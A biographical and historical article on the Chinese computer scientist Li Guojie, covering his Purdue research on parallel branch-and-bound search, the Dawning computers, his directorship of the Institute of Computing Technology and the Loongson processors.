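# Li Guojie: a career in Chinese computing, from Purdue to the Institute of Computing Technology and Dawning

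## Education and doctoral research, 1943 to 1986

Li Guojie is a Chinese computer scientist, born in 1943 in Shaoyang, Hunan province. He led the centre that built the first Dawning computers, chaired the company that sells them, and directed the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing from 1999 to 2011. Dawning computers are parallel machines, in which several processors work on one problem at the same time. Under Li, the institute began to design the Loongson processors. Li (2022) counts the Dawning computers and Loongson processors among the mainstream products of China's drive to control its own information technology, and calls his part in that drive "a little contribution".

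The Institute of Computing Technology (ICT) dates from 1956 and belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the state body that runs more than a hundred research institutes. Li's institute finished the Dawning 3000 computer in 2000. *Dr. Guojie Li*, Purdue University's profile of him as a former student, gives the machine's speed as 400 gigaflops, or 400 billion arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second.

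### From a steelworks to graduate school

Li came to computing late. In 1960 he won a place at an agricultural machinery college in Hunan, but the college closed and he became a mechanic at an iron and steel works. He entered Peking University in 1962 to study physics and graduated in 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, when the state sent many graduates to farms and factories. According to the Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Li Guojie* (2022), he was posted to a military reclamation farm in Guizhou, in the south-west, then to a transistor factory there, and from 1973 to a computer factory back in Shaoyang. He became a graduate student in 1978 and took his master's degree in 1981, at 38.

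Biographies disagree about which university gave him that degree. The Forum and Purdue name the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), whose main campus is in Hefei, while others name the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. USTC belongs to CAS, and from 1978 it ran a graduate school in Beijing for students attached to the academy's institutes. That school became the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences but took that name only in 2012, so USTC is the right name for 1981. The note on Li at the end of *Computational Efficiency of Parallel Combinatorial OR-Tree Searches* (Li and Wah, 1990) credits the degree to USTC and ICT together.

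That year Li left for Purdue University in Indiana to do a doctorate in electrical engineering. His supervisor, Benjamin Wah, had finished his own doctorate at Berkeley in 1979 and worked on computers for search problems. Wah moved to the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 1985, and Li went there too, as a postdoctoral researcher in its Coordinated Science Laboratory from August 1985 to December 1986. His Purdue thesis is dated December 1985, so he seems to have started at Illinois some months before completing the degree.

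The thesis, *Parallel Processing of Combinatorial Search Problems* (1985), deals with problems in which a program must find a good combination among candidates whose number grows extremely fast with the size of the problem, such as routing a salesman, scheduling jobs or proving a theorem. Li started from the difficulty that designers could not predict how fast a parallel search machine would run, which made it hard to decide what to build. He sorted the problems by the shape of their search trees. In an AND-tree, a program must solve every part of the problem, while in an OR-tree, solving any one branch is enough. For AND-trees, Li worked out the best size of task to give each processor. For logic programs, which mix AND with OR, he proposed a search strategy that could run on a multiprocessor design called MANIP-2. He and Wah developed the work on OR-trees furthest, using a method called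 branch and bound.

### Branch and bound

Suppose a courier wants the cheapest route through thirty towns. Checking every route would take far too long. Branch and bound splits the routes into groups, say by which town comes first, then splits each group by which town comes second, and so on. The groups form a tree with the whole problem at its root. Each group is a node, and splitting it is called expanding the node. For every node, the program computes a lower bound, a cost that no route in the group can be below. It also stores the cheapest complete route found so far, called the incumbent. If a node's lower bound is at or above the incumbent's cost, no route in that group can be cheaper than the incumbent, so the program discards the group without examining it further. When no nodes remain, the incumbent is the cheapest route.

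The order in which a program searches a tree matters a great deal. Depth-first search follows one branch to the bottom before trying the next. Breadth-first search finishes each level before going deeper, and best-first search takes the node with the lowest bound. Li and Wah treat all three as one procedure, in which each node has a number h and the program expands the node with the smallest h.

They also allow two refinements. The first is an allowance ε for programs that need only a nearly optimal answer. The program drops a node as soon as the node's lower bound reaches z/(1 + ε), where z is the value of the best solution found so far, and its final answer then has a value at most (1 + ε) times the optimum. The second, a dominance test, compares two nodes directly. In the knapsack problem, one partial packing dominates another made from the same set of objects if it has at least as much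 profit and no more weight, and the program can discard the dominated packing.

### Slowdowns and bonuses

With k processors, a search can expand the k nodes with the smallest h in each step instead of one, but doubling the processors often doesn't halve the number of steps. In *Anomalies in Parallel Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*, Lai and Sahni (1984) showed that a search can take longer with more processors, and that it can also speed up by more than the ratio of the processor numbers. In their experiments on knapsack and travelling-salesman problems, the speed-up stayed close to the number of processors only up to about 16.

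Li and his supervisor were working on the same problem. In a 1984 conference paper, *How to Cope with Anomalies in Parallel Approximate Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*, Li and Wah found that anomalies were rare when the program had to find the exact optimum and frequent when it could accept approximations. A journal article, *Coping with Anomalies in Parallel Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*, followed in 1986. Their fullest account is the 1990 paper, which they submitted in March 1986, when both were at Illinois.

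An invented example shows where a bonus comes from. One processor searches depth-first for the lowest cost. It expands the root and then eight nodes on the left, where the best solution costs 15. It cannot skip any of the eight, because each has a lower bound of 12, which is below 15. It then turns right and finds a solution of cost 10 at the second node, after 1 + 8 + 2 = 11 steps.

When two processors share the tree, each works on its own side after the root is expanded. Step 1 expands the root, step 2 expands the first node on each side, and step 3 expands the second node on each side, which finds the solution of cost 10. The six nodes still waiting on the left have bounds of 12, so the program discards them and stops. Two processors therefore take 3 steps instead of 11, a speed-up of about 3.7.

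The surplus comes from avoided work, since the two processors expand five nodes where the single processor expanded eleven. A single processor using best-first search could have avoided that work too. The nodes on the right lead to a cost of 10, so their lower bounds are 10 or less, and the search would have gone right at once and finished in three steps. Part of the surplus is therefore due to the poor order in which the single processor searched. Li and Wah concede that one should in general compare the best serial method with the best parallel one. They compare each strategy with itself because the general comparison would involve too many special cases.

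A slowdown has the same cause. In one of their trees, with ε = 0.1, two processors find the optimal solution, of cost 9, in the fourth step. Since 9/1.1 is about 8.18, the program can then discard a subtree whose bounds lie between 8.2 and 9. A third processor cannot stay idle in step 3, so it expands a node that two processors would not have expanded, and the next step is spent on that node's children. If the subtree is large, three processors finish later than two. In another tree, where the program discards nothing, four processors need five steps and five processors need six.

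### The conditions

Li and Wah proved that an exact search never takes more steps with k processors than with one if every parent comes before its children in the search order and no two nodes have the same heuristic value h. If the program uses dominance tests, the result also requires that a node eliminate another only when it comes earlier in the order and its lower bound is no higher than the other's.

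A node is essential if one processor working alone would expand it. Under these conditions, every parallel step expands at least one essential node, and the search ends when none are left. The number of steps therefore cannot exceed the number of essential nodes, which is the number of steps the single processor needs. This argument can fail when nodes tie, because the parallel search may choose a different node from the serial one. The ordinary versions of all three strategies allow ties. They can be broken by giving every node a path number, a string of digits that records which branch leads to it at each level, and expanding the tied node with the smaller number first.

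Dominance tests can fail in a similar way when two partial packings of a knapsack have equal profit and equal weight. Each packing dominates the other, so a program may drop the one that the serial search would have used. The paper therefore redefines the test to keep whichever of the two comes earlier in the order.

Approximate searches are harder to protect. Best-first search remains safe under the same conditions, but depth-first and breadth-first searches must also produce their complete solutions in the same order as a single processor would. Keeping the lowest of several solutions found in one step can change that order. Suppose the lowest is 75. With a 10 per cent allowance, the program then drops the branches that lead to a solution of 70, the only one low enough to discard a huge subtree elsewhere. Li and Wah's update rule instead takes the earliest acceptable solution in the search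 order, then tests the others against it. This restores the serial order for breadth-first search, and for depth-first search when all complete solutions lie at the bottom of the tree, as in knapsack problems.

They could prove less about preserving the bonus, a speed-up greater than k. They give a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, so a designer can keep the bonus possible but cannot guarantee it. In an exact search, the bonus can occur only if the search order somewhere departs from strictly increasing lower bounds, or if a dominance test lets a later node eliminate an earlier one. Depth-first search meets the first requirement in the invented tree because it puts nodes with bounds of 12 ahead of nodes with bounds of 10 or less. Best-first search also meets it whenever several nodes share a lower bound. Breaking the ties in h therefore removes the risk of a slowdown and leaves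 a bonus possible. Approximate searches can gain the bonus without meeting either requirement.

All this concerns the move from one processor to many. The guarantee against slowdown is weaker when going from, say, four processors to five, and it depends on the width of the tree, which is the number of essential nodes divided by the number of levels. A tree with a million essential nodes and 50 levels has a width of 20,000. If few of its nodes have bounds equal to the optimal cost, a best-first search never slows down between any two processor counts up to 141, roughly the square root of the width. Depth-first search has a narrower safe range. In a simulated vertex-cover problem, which asks for the fewest points that touch every line of a network, the theory ruled out a slowdown up to four processors, and one occurred at 13. Breadth-first search without dominance tests never slows down when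 processors are added.

### How many processors are worth having

The same analysis answers the designer's original question. For an exact best-first search without dominance tests, let T be the number of steps that one processor needs and h the number of levels in the tree (a different use of the letter). Then k processors need at most

T/k + h(k − 1)/k

steps. The first term is a perfect division of the work. The second is the price of the steps in which some processors have nothing essential to do, and there can be at most h such steps, because each of them clears the shallowest level that still holds essential work. With T at a million, h at 50 and 1,000 processors, the limit is 1,049 steps, against an ideal of 1,000. Up to 2,223 processors would each deliver at least 90 per cent of their worth.

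Li and Wah checked the formula against two simulated knapsack problems with 35 objects each. On 256 processors, the problem with a tree about 2,023 nodes wide reached 93 per cent of the ideal speed-up, and the one with a tree 188 nodes wide reached 48 per cent. This finding was useful for planning parallel machines because earlier studies had found near-proportional speed-up only for small numbers of processors.

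The result holds for an idealised machine in which all processors finish each step before any starts the next, and it measures time in steps rather than seconds. Best-first search also has to store many waiting nodes, and the time spent moving them in and out of main memory can cancel its advantage over depth-first search. The two men expected parallel machines mostly to speed up feasible work, not to make hopeless problems solvable. In *Mitigating Anomalies in Parallel Branch-and-Bound Based Algorithms for Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Optimization*, Palkar and Mahajan (2022) extended the idea of a search order without ties to other parts of modern optimisation programs, such as the routines that decide how to split a problem.

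### Systolic arrays and a book on computers for AI

At Purdue Li and Wah also worked on systolic arrays, grids of simple processors that pass data to their neighbours in a fixed rhythm. To multiply two matrices, each cell multiplies the two numbers that reach it, adds the product to a running total and passes the numbers on. Kung's *Why Systolic Architectures?* (1982) explained that such arrays perform many computations for each access to memory. Kung also remarked that engineers designed most special-purpose systems ad hoc. In 1985 Li and Wah published a systematic method, which describes an array by the speed at which each stream of data moves, the spacing of the data within the stream and the time between successive computations. Equations relate these quantities so that the right numbers meet in the right cell at the right time. The designer then searches for the values that satisfy the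 equations and give the most efficient array. The method also applies to filtering signals and inverting triangular matrices. Li's thesis included arrays for dynamic programming, which solves a problem stage by stage. A later thesis from Wah's group, *Mapping Regular Recursive Algorithms*, used a similar "General Parameter Method".

In 1986 Li and Wah edited *Computers for artificial intelligence applications*, a 648-page tutorial volume from the IEEE Computer Society Press. Purdue University, where Li had studied, calls it "top-selling" but gives no figures. "Computers for AI" then included many kinds of hardware. Wah edited a magazine issue on the subject at about the same time. According to the bibliography site researchr, it had articles on the Symbolics computers, built to run the programming language Lisp, on the experimental parallel machines FAIM-1 and DADO2, and on the Connection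 Machine, which joined thousands of very simple processors. Li returned to China in January 1987, and his next job led him to build his own machines.

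## The intelligent computing centre and the first Dawning computers, 1987 to 1999

Li joined ICT when he returned to China, and the institute made him a professor in 1989. By then the 863 Programme, a state programme of high-technology research named after the year and month it began, March 1986, was funding new computers. Its subjects ranged from biotechnology to lasers, and a panel of experts ran each one. Subject 306 was intelligent computers.

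In March 1990 the state created the National Research Center for Intelligent Computing Systems (NCIC) under that subject and housed it at ICT. According to the centre's mid-1990s page, *National Research Center for Intelligent Computing System*, the expert panel and the State Science and Technology Commission, then China's science ministry, supervised the work, and the commission chose the director from experts across the country. It chose Li, who led the centre but did not found it. The centre's original task came from the state plan.

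In his 2022 essay, Li recalled that when he was appointed, an official of the commission told him that China had plenty of scholars who wrote articles, but what it lacked most was strategic scientists like Deng Jiaxian. Deng, a physicist who led the design of China's first nuclear weapons, had earned his doctorate at Purdue, and Li took him as a model.

The next year Li took a delegation from the centre to the United States, where they met a well-known Chinese-American scientist whom he does not name. The scientist attacked the 863 Programme and told them that China should make keyboards, mice and monitors and not overreach itself with high-performance computers. Li concluded that China would always crawl along behind others if it left its planning to people who had lived abroad for years and had no patriotic feeling. The story comes only from Li, who told it 31 years later to support his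 view that patriotism is the first quality of a strategic scientist. The advice made some commercial sense, because Chinese factories could sell monitors at once, while nobody knew who would buy a Chinese supercomputer.

There was demand for fast machines, but the United States and its allies had limited exports to communist countries since 1949 through a committee called CoCom. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, write that until the mid-1980s nearly every computer sold to such a country needed official approval. Fu (2009), in *The Dawning High-performance Computer*, a history that draws on an interview with Li, describes an American machine that a Chinese oil-exploration company bought around 1990. The US government allowed the sale only for oil work. The computer stood in a glass-walled room, and American engineers held the key and could watch everything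 the Chinese operators did. Song Jian, the head of the commission, called the glass house a disgrace to China.

### A machine for Prolog or a standard computer

The 863 plan called for an intelligent computer, and the influential example was Japan's Fifth Generation project, begun in 1982 to build machines for languages such as Prolog. A Prolog programmer writes facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions. Given the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer tries the rules until it finds that Ann is Carol's grandparent. In a large program this becomes a search through a tree of AND and OR branches, a kind of search Li had studied at Purdue. Fifth Generation machines had special circuits to speed up the search.

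The alternative was a general parallel computer with ordinary microprocessors, on which AI would run as software. Fu reports a long dispute over the choice. Parallel computing was young and uncertain, and most builders of large machines, in China and elsewhere, were used to designing their own processor boards. The group that settled it included Li; Ji Fusheng, chief engineer of the commission's high-technology department; and Wang Chengwei of the 863 expert panel.

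They decided against the Prolog machine, mainly because the computer industry had already settled on common standards. A computer outside those standards could not run the software everyone else was writing. It also would not benefit from the yearly improvements in standard chips, whose makers spread the cost of each new design over enormous sales. American makers of Lisp machines were already in trouble for this reason.

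The centre chose a multiprocessor server as its first product. Such servers gave more computing for the money than minicomputers or IBM mainframes, and no foreign company had a monopoly on them because the technology was immature abroad too. The hard part was software, which suited China better than competing in chipmaking, and a team that had mastered one model could go on to develop a whole series. Science and Technology Daily's *Overtaking from a Standing Start* (2014) adds that a general-purpose machine could serve the new Internet applications, but this seems like hindsight because the decision was made in about 1990.

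Fu and the newspaper both praise the choice, but they wrote after the outcome was known. Still, the argument about standards does explain what went wrong in Japan, where the main project ended in 1992 without commercial success while ordinary workstations kept getting faster. NCIC kept its name and did its AI work in software, including programs to read printed and handwritten Chinese and to translate between languages.

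### Dawning-1

Dawning-1 was a symmetric multiprocessor, a computer in which several equal processors share one memory and one operating system. If two processors handle train ticket sales from a common list, both can read any entry directly, so the programmer doesn't have to divide the list between them. But if both read the entry for the last free seat at the same time, the seat may be sold twice, so the first processor to reach an entry must lock it until it has finished. Each processor also keeps copies of recently used data nearby, and when one changes an entry, the hardware has to cancel the others' copies.

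All this traffic runs over a shared path to memory, so each processor spends more time waiting as designers add more of them. *Changing High Performance Computer Technology Is Making Export Control More Difficult*, from the Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives, gives a range of two to about 128 processors for such machines and lists easier programming and low cost as their main advantages.

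Locks were also the main difficulty in the operating system. Ordinary Unix was designed for only one processor at a time to run its core, the kernel, so on a machine with several processors the others would have to wait. NCIC's programmers changed the kernel so that several processors could run it at once. They called the result SNIX. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Dawning 1* (2024) dates it to 1992 and calls it China's first parallel Unix. The team also added multithreading, which splits a program into strands that different processors can run at the same time.

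In 1992 the 863 Programme gave the project 2 million yuan, about 360,000 dollars at the official rate. Because buying parts in China was slow and the centre lacked design tools and workshops, it sent five people, among them Chen Hong'an and Fan Jianping, to Silicon Valley, where they worked solely on the project for 11 months. They returned in February 1993 with a few partly tested circuit boards, and the finished computer passed a state appraisal that October. Fu compares this year of development with the five or six years that Chinese supercomputers had taken in the 1980s. ICT's Model 757, finished in 1983, had involved more than 80 organisations.

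Most of the people under Li had just finished a master's degree or a doctorate. In 2022 he wrote that he had made no major technical invention since his return, and that he took comfort in the twenty or thirty young colleagues who had become leading figures in computing.

The processors were Motorola 88100s, imported from the United States. *HPCN in China*, a set of slides from the European research consortium ERCIM, lists models with 4 to 16 processors. SNIX started from Unix source code that the centre had bought from the American company AT&T. The Chinese contribution was the design of the system and the changes to the kernel. Fu is inconsistent about the boards, first writing that the five engineers brought Dawning-1 boards home in 1993, and then that Dawning developed its own motherboards only some years afterwards.

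Dawning-1's speed is usually given as 640 million operations a second. Some accounts call these floating-point operations, but the figure is more likely a theoretical peak for simple instructions on the largest model, at 40 million a second for each of its 16 processors. Even if that many floating-point operations were right, Dawning-1 was much slower than the fastest computers of the time. The June 1994 list (TOP500, 1994), which ranks computers by their measured speed in solving a large system of equations, has an Intel machine at Sandia National Laboratories in first place with 143.4 gigaflops (billion floating-point operations a second), more than 200 times Dawning-1's figure.

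Dawning-1 is more fairly compared with other servers of the same type. The Select Committee describes a mid-1990s Silicon Graphics multiprocessor, priced at about a million dollars, with 18 processors each rated at 300 million or more floating-point operations a second. Dawning-1 was several times slower per processor, but it was an advance because a Chinese team could now design such a server and alter its operating system.

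### Dawning 1000

The centre's next machine, finished in May 1995, was a massively parallel processor. Each processor in such a machine has its own memory and exchanges data with the others by sending messages through a network. The processors don't share a common path that could get congested, so a builder can add more of them almost without limit. The programmer has to divide the problem among them.

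If 32 processors share a weather map of 320 rows with 320 points each, each processor holds ten rows, or 3,200 points. Calculating the next hour's weather at a point requires the values at neighbouring points, so before every step a processor in the middle of the map must fetch one row from the processor above and one from the processor below, a total of 640 values. With 64 processors, each has only 1,600 points to calculate but still has to fetch 640 values. Communication therefore takes up a larger share of the time, and each added processor brings a smaller gain. Li's formulas at Purdue had not included this communication time.

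For this reason, massively parallel machines rarely came near their advertised peak speed. The Select Committee reports that well-tuned programs could reach 80 to 90 per cent of the peak on a Cray, a vector computer that processes long rows of numbers like an assembly line, while programs on parallel machines typically reached 10 to 20 per cent.

Li was chief designer of the Dawning 1000, according to Purdue University. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *High-Performance Computing* (2020) gives it 36 processing nodes and a peak speed of 2.5 gigaflops. ERCIM counts 32 nodes, and the other four probably handled input, output and control. Fu writes that it was the first Chinese parallel machine to exceed 1 gigaflops in actual use, but does not name the test.

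Neither account names the processor. It was probably Intel's i860, an American chip that could perform up to 80 million operations a second on 32-bit numbers when running at 40 megahertz. Thirty-two of them would give 2.56 gigaflops. If the machine did use the i860, the 2.5 gigaflops figure is slightly inflated compared with the TOP500 figures, which are for 64-bit numbers.

Xiao (1995), in *Breakthrough in computer technology*, reported that experts convened by the State Science and Technology Commission judged Dawning 1000 to be of international standard. The commission also supervised NCIC, so the sponsor had chosen the judges. Their verdict was defensible as far as the design goes. *Comparison and Analysis of Four MPCs*, a Chinese technical paper, treats Dawning 1000 as one of four typical machines of its kind, beside the American CM-5E, KSR2 and Paragon, and compares the networks that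 connect their processors.

The judgement is harder to defend on speed. TOP500's *XP/S10* lists a Paragon that a Hong Kong university installed in 1994. It had a measured speed of 4.33 gigaflops and ranked only 190th in the world in June 1995. A year later CAS itself installed a foreign machine at its network centre. TOP500 lists that machine with half as many processors as Dawning 1000 and a much higher speed.

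| Machine | Date | Processors | Peak, gigaflops | Measured, gigaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawning 1000, Beijing | finished 1995 | 32, in 36 nodes | 2.5 | above 1 |
| Intel Paragon XP/S10, Hong Kong | installed 1994 | 140 | 7.00 | 4.33 |
| Silicon Graphics machine, CAS network centre | installed 1996 | 16 | 6.24 | 4.53 |
| Intel XP/S140, Sandia | on the list of June 1994 | 3,680 | 184.00 | 143.40 |

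Chinese accounts often credit the early Dawning computers with breaking the Western embargo, but they disagree about which one. Science and Technology Daily reports that CoCom lifted its ban on computers capable of a billion operations a second on the third day after the launch of Dawning-1, in 1993. Fu writes that the United States lifted it on the third day after the launch of Dawning 1000, in 1995. A government can't prepare such a decision in three days, so in either case the change must have been under way before the launch.

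Goodman and colleagues studied the controls for the American government in 1995 and attributed their decline mostly to the spread of powerful microprocessors, workstations and networks. They estimated that the United States could no longer effectively control any machine below 4,000 to 5,000 million theoretical operations a second, whoever made it. Their analysis also included computers that China, Russia and India had built for themselves, so the Dawning machines may have added something to the case for relaxing the rules.

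### The company and its first customers

The centre had meant from the start to sell its work. Sources give at least three different years for the founding of the Dawning company. According to NCIC's page, the centre set it up in 1993 to sell the Dawning-1 computer, a program for reading printed Chinese, and a publishing system. ERCIM gives June 1993. Fu gives 1995, and Chelsio's *Dawning*, a business partner's description, gives June 1995. Other histories give 1996. Most likely, the centre opened a small sales company in 1993, and a larger one with outside capital replaced it in 1995. The 1996 date may refer to the start of business.

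According to Fu, the technology of Dawning-1 went into the company in 1995 as intellectual property worth 20 million yuan, ten times what the state had granted for the machine's development in 1992. Science and Technology Daily says that this stake attracted money from investors but does not name them. The science and electronics ministries and the Chinese Academy of Sciences promoted the new firm. Li was its chairman as well as director of the centre, though neither account says when he became chairman. NCIC merged into the company as its research department and returned to ICT only in 2000.

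According to ERCIM's slides, the company aimed for a tenth of the Chinese market for high-performance computers, with sales of 250 to 300 machines in 1996 and about 1,000 in 1997. NCIC opened a joint laboratory with Motorola in 1996. On Song Jian's instructions, the state set up several national high-performance computing centres with Dawning 1000 machines, which gave the company customers it did not have to compete for.

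Other buyers were harder to find. Fu calls the use of both early machines disappointing and blames SNIX, the software the team was proudest of. Oil companies and banks bought their programs abroad, compiled for a particular system, and had no source code they could adapt. Because NCIC had altered the kernel, these programs would not run on a Dawning. The 1990 panel had rejected the Prolog machine for departing from industry standards, but the operating system on its own computers did the same. According to Fu's summary of a 2007 interview with Li, the centre in those years had stressed its own technology and neglected applications.

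For the next model, the Dawning 2000, Li ordered the team not to change any of the code in IBM's Unix, which ran on each node. They would write only the software above it, which managed all the nodes as one computer.

Ji Fusheng, who later headed the ministry's high-technology department, defended the investment on other grounds. He said foreign suppliers changed their offers whenever Dawning bid against them, and Chinese customers saved far more as a result than the state had spent on Dawning. Ji had helped to choose the project, and Fu, who quotes him, gives no figures for the savings. Foreign makers still dominated the Chinese market for parallel computers in the late 1990s.

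### Election and prizes

The early Dawning computers won awards before they found customers. In 1994 Dawning-1 received the highest grade of CAS's own award for progress in science and technology. It also seems to have won a second-class national award in 1995, since Sun Ninghui, a student of Li's who worked on the Dawning machines, received one that year. Dawning 1000 won first prize in the National Science and Technology Progress Award in 1997.

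Li became a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) in 1995, the year Dawning 1000 appeared. The CAE, founded by the state in 1994, is a national honorary and advisory body whose members elect new ones. He also won two personal awards, the Ho Leung Ho Lee prize in 1994 and the Wang Danping prize in 1998.

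## Directing the Institute of Computing Technology, 1999 to 2011

Li was director of ICT from December 1999 to January 2011. The institute had built China's first general-purpose electronic computer in the 1950s. Since then, an institute of microelectronics, an institute of software, a computing centre and a network centre had broken away from it, according to *0-1 Chip Breakthrough*, a Peking University business case by Xiao Ting and Zhai Yao (2022).

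In 1984, eleven ICT researchers founded the company now called Lenovo. According to Marukawa Tomoo's *Legend Group*, ICT gave them 200,000 yuan and a 20-square-metre gatehouse, and they tried selling vegetables, roller skates and digital watches before they succeeded with computers. The company operated independently and treated the institute as one source of technology among several. In 1998 Lenovo took over the institute, its parent, but the arrangement failed. Li (2025) concluded in *Vigorously Promote Technological Innovation Oriented towards Industrial Development* that a company laboratory and a national institute have different aims, so the state cannot simply turn one into the other.

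Hou Xingyu (2003), in *To Be the "Lead Goose" of China's Information Industry*, writes that ICT sank to a low point at the end of the century, when it was lost, scattered, disorderly and weak. The article's account of the recovery is the institute's own version, since Hou handled Communist Party affairs in its general office and ends the article by praising the leadership under Li.

Extra money for reform came from the Knowledge Innovation Programme, through which CAS reorganised its institutes. *CAS to Push Forward Over all Knowledge Innovation Project* (Li Heng, 2001) traces the programme to a report that CAS sent to the central government in late 1997. President Jiang Zemin endorsed it in February 1998. A trial ran from that June to the end of 2000, a general phase followed until 2005, and a last phase was to end in 2010. ICT joined the trial in 1998, so Li Guojie inherited the programme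 and did not have to argue for it.

### Fewer subjects and a new way to share out money

The reform took three years. In 2000 ICT decided what kind of body it was, in 2001 it settled its research goals, and in 2002 it wrote a strategy document to guide it for the next five to ten years. The document defined ICT as a national institute whose two main jobs were to lead large state projects in computing and to develop technology that the whole industry could use.

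Until then the institute had spread its work over many areas. Li's strategy put most of the effort into chip design, system design and applied research, under the slogan "narrow band, high amplitude". The work still covered a fairly wide range. Besides processors and high-performance computers, Hou lists compilers, new Internet protocols, network terminals, software for processing text and images, algorithms for biology, and processors that turn radar signals from aircraft and satellites into pictures. Three names were to represent the institute in public: Loongson for its processors, Dawning for its large computers, and Vega for its work on grids, which join computers at different sites.

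In 2003 ICT also revised its rules so that a group's results affected its share of funding, with quality counting for more than quantity. A yearly count of results would have hurt processor teams, which can work for years before producing a chip, so evaluators judged long projects on progress and promise, and researchers with a good record could go longer between reviews. The institute favoured projects that crossed laboratory boundaries and gave young researchers extra support.

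Hou calls ICT the best place in the country to train graduate students in computer science, although the national assessment cited in the same passage ranked it fourth. The article describes what Li's institute set out to do, but it gives no figures for staff, budget or income, so it does not show how much the reform improved the institute's finances.

### Four ways out of the laboratory

The institute set up an investment company in 2002 to manage its stakes in firms. It transferred technology to industry in four ways. One, modeled on Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, used joint laboratories with companies, incubators for new ones, and firms to which ICT contributed technology instead of cash. Another was to supply small and medium-sized companies with patents, which ICT licensed, sold, exchanged for shares or released without charge.

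ICT started with a majority stake in a few favoured firms and let it shrink as they sold new shares to investors. If ICT held 60 of a company's 100 shares and the company sold 100 new ones, ICT's stake would fall from 60 to 30 per cent, and the company would have money to grow. If ICT had insisted on keeping control, it would have had to find that money itself.

The fourth way was to open branches with local governments outside Beijing. The branches worked close to customers on what local industry needed, and this was intended to let headquarters do more original research. According to Hou, the branches greatly sped up the transfer of results.

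ICT's list of Li's writings as director includes a talk called "Rich Water Should Flow into Other People's Fields", a reversal of a Chinese proverb about keeping good things in the family. In his 2025 essay, Li, whose chairmanship of Dawning gave him a stake in the matter, judged that founding companies had the clearest effect of all the institute's methods. He said ICT founded Dawning and Loongson because it could find no better way to bring high-performance computers and processors to market.

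### Loongson

At the end of the 1990s, China assembled large numbers of personal computers but imported their processors. According to CGTN's *Backgrounder* (2019), ICT started a project in May 2001 to build a processor, out of concern that the American government might force Intel to stop supplying China.

The institute gave the work to Hu Weiwu, who had never designed a processor. This seems to have been deliberate, since one of Li's essays is called "Give Important Projects to Young People Who Lack Experience", and he had staffed Dawning-1 similarly. Hu shared the leadership at first. Writing in 2003, Hou named Tang Zhimin, Hu and Zhang Zhimin, in that order, as heads of the design team.

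CGTN (2022) put the investment at more than 400 million yuan, or about 57 million dollars, without specifying who paid or over how many years. The sum probably covers state grants over most of the decade, because the team's publications acknowledge the 863 Programme and other national funds.

A processor can run only programs written in its instruction set, the list of basic commands, such as "add" or "fetch from memory", that its circuits can carry out. Loongson (Godson in early English reports) used MIPS, an American instruction set, so the team could start with existing compilers and operating systems. This avoided the mistake of SNIX, the altered Unix that had kept commercial programs off the first Dawning computers. But programs for ordinary personal computers used Intel's instruction set and would not run on a Loongson without translation. The company did not release its own instruction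 set until 2021.

In October 2001, five months after work began, CERNET's *China-Make CPU Chip Developed* (2001) reported that scientists had developed the chip. This was probably a prototype of the design on programmable circuits, since the team dates Loongson 1 to 2002. CERNET's *China's First CPU Chip Developed* (2001) had already announced another Chinese 32-bit processor, Fangzhou-1, in July. The Loongson team calls its chip China's first *general-purpose* 32-bit processor, a claim that depends on treating Fangzhou-1 as a chip for special devices.

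Clendenin (2003), in *Chinese start-up readies 64-bit processor*, describes the 2002 chip as a 32-bit, 266-megahertz part for embedded equipment such as network terminals. By August 2002, Intel was selling a 2.8-gigahertz Pentium 4, with about ten times the clock rate. The team had hoped to match the Pentium II, a 1997 processor, within a year of the 2001 announcement, which would still have left it about five years behind.

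Loongson processors improved quickly after that. *The Godson Processors* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2011) tracks their progress with SPEC CPU2000, a set of test programs on which a 300-megahertz Sun workstation scores 100. Loongson 2E, which the paper dates to 2005, scored more than 500. Each of the last three models had tripled the score of the one before, so Loongson 2B of 2003 must have scored about 55, roughly half the workstation's score. Intel's first Pentium 4 had scored a little over 500 in November 2000, so Loongson was still about five years behind Intel after improving about ninefold in two years.

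The version for sale, Loongson 2F, came out in 2008 with about the same performance. Its advantage was low power consumption, 3 to 5 watts at one gigahertz. In 2006 the team had founded a company, Lemote, in Changshu, Jiangsu province, to build cheap computers around Loongson chips, and schools in the province bought more than 150,000 machines with the 2F. Because the buyers were public schools in the company's home province, these sales are weak evidence of how the chip would have done with private customers. A second company, Loongson Technology, followed in Beijing in 2008 to sell the processors themselves.

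Loongson 3 was for servers and supercomputers. The 3A of 2010 had four processor cores, each of which could complete four floating-point operations per clock tick. At one gigahertz this gives 4 × 4 = 16 gigaflops. The 3B doubled the number of cores to eight and added wide vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once. Each core had two of these units, and each unit could do four multiplications and four additions per tick, so the chip's peak was 8 × 2 × 8 = 128 gigaflops, though few programs come near such a peak. The chip used about 40 watts, which Hu and colleagues claim gave it the best ratio of peak speed to power of any commercial processor at the time.

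The 3A was about four years behind Intel in manufacturing. It had 65-nanometre features, and Intel had been selling four-core 65-nanometre processors since late 2006. *China's Godson gets vector boost, aims for 28 nm* (Merritt, 2010) reported that Hu planned to skip a step and go straight to 28 nanometres.

### The Dawning computers on the TOP500 list

The Dawning machines of these years, which used foreign processors, did much better against foreign competition. They were clusters, in which hundreds or thousands of complete servers work together over a fast network. ICT and the Dawning company designed the servers, the network connections and the software that managed each cluster. Sun Ninghui, Li's former student, led much of this work and succeeded him as director.

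The 400-gigaflops Dawning 3000 used IBM processors. By 2003 the institute had Dawning 4000L, which Hou says could exceed 3 teraflops (3,000 gigaflops). The next three machines reached the top ten of the TOP500 list.

| Machine | List | Processors | Peak, teraflops | Measured, teraflops | Place | Fastest machine on that list, teraflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawning 4000A | June 2004 | AMD | 11.3 | 8.06 | 10th | 35.9 |
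| Dawning 5000A | November 2008 | AMD | 233 | 181 | 10th | 1,105 |
| Nebulae | June 2010 | Intel and Nvidia | 2,984 | 1,271 | 2nd | 1,759 |

The first two went to the Shanghai Supercomputer Center. They used AMD's Opteron, which runs the same programs as Intel's chips, so their users could run a great deal of existing software. Dawning 5000A used a version of Microsoft Windows for the benchmark run that determined its ranking.

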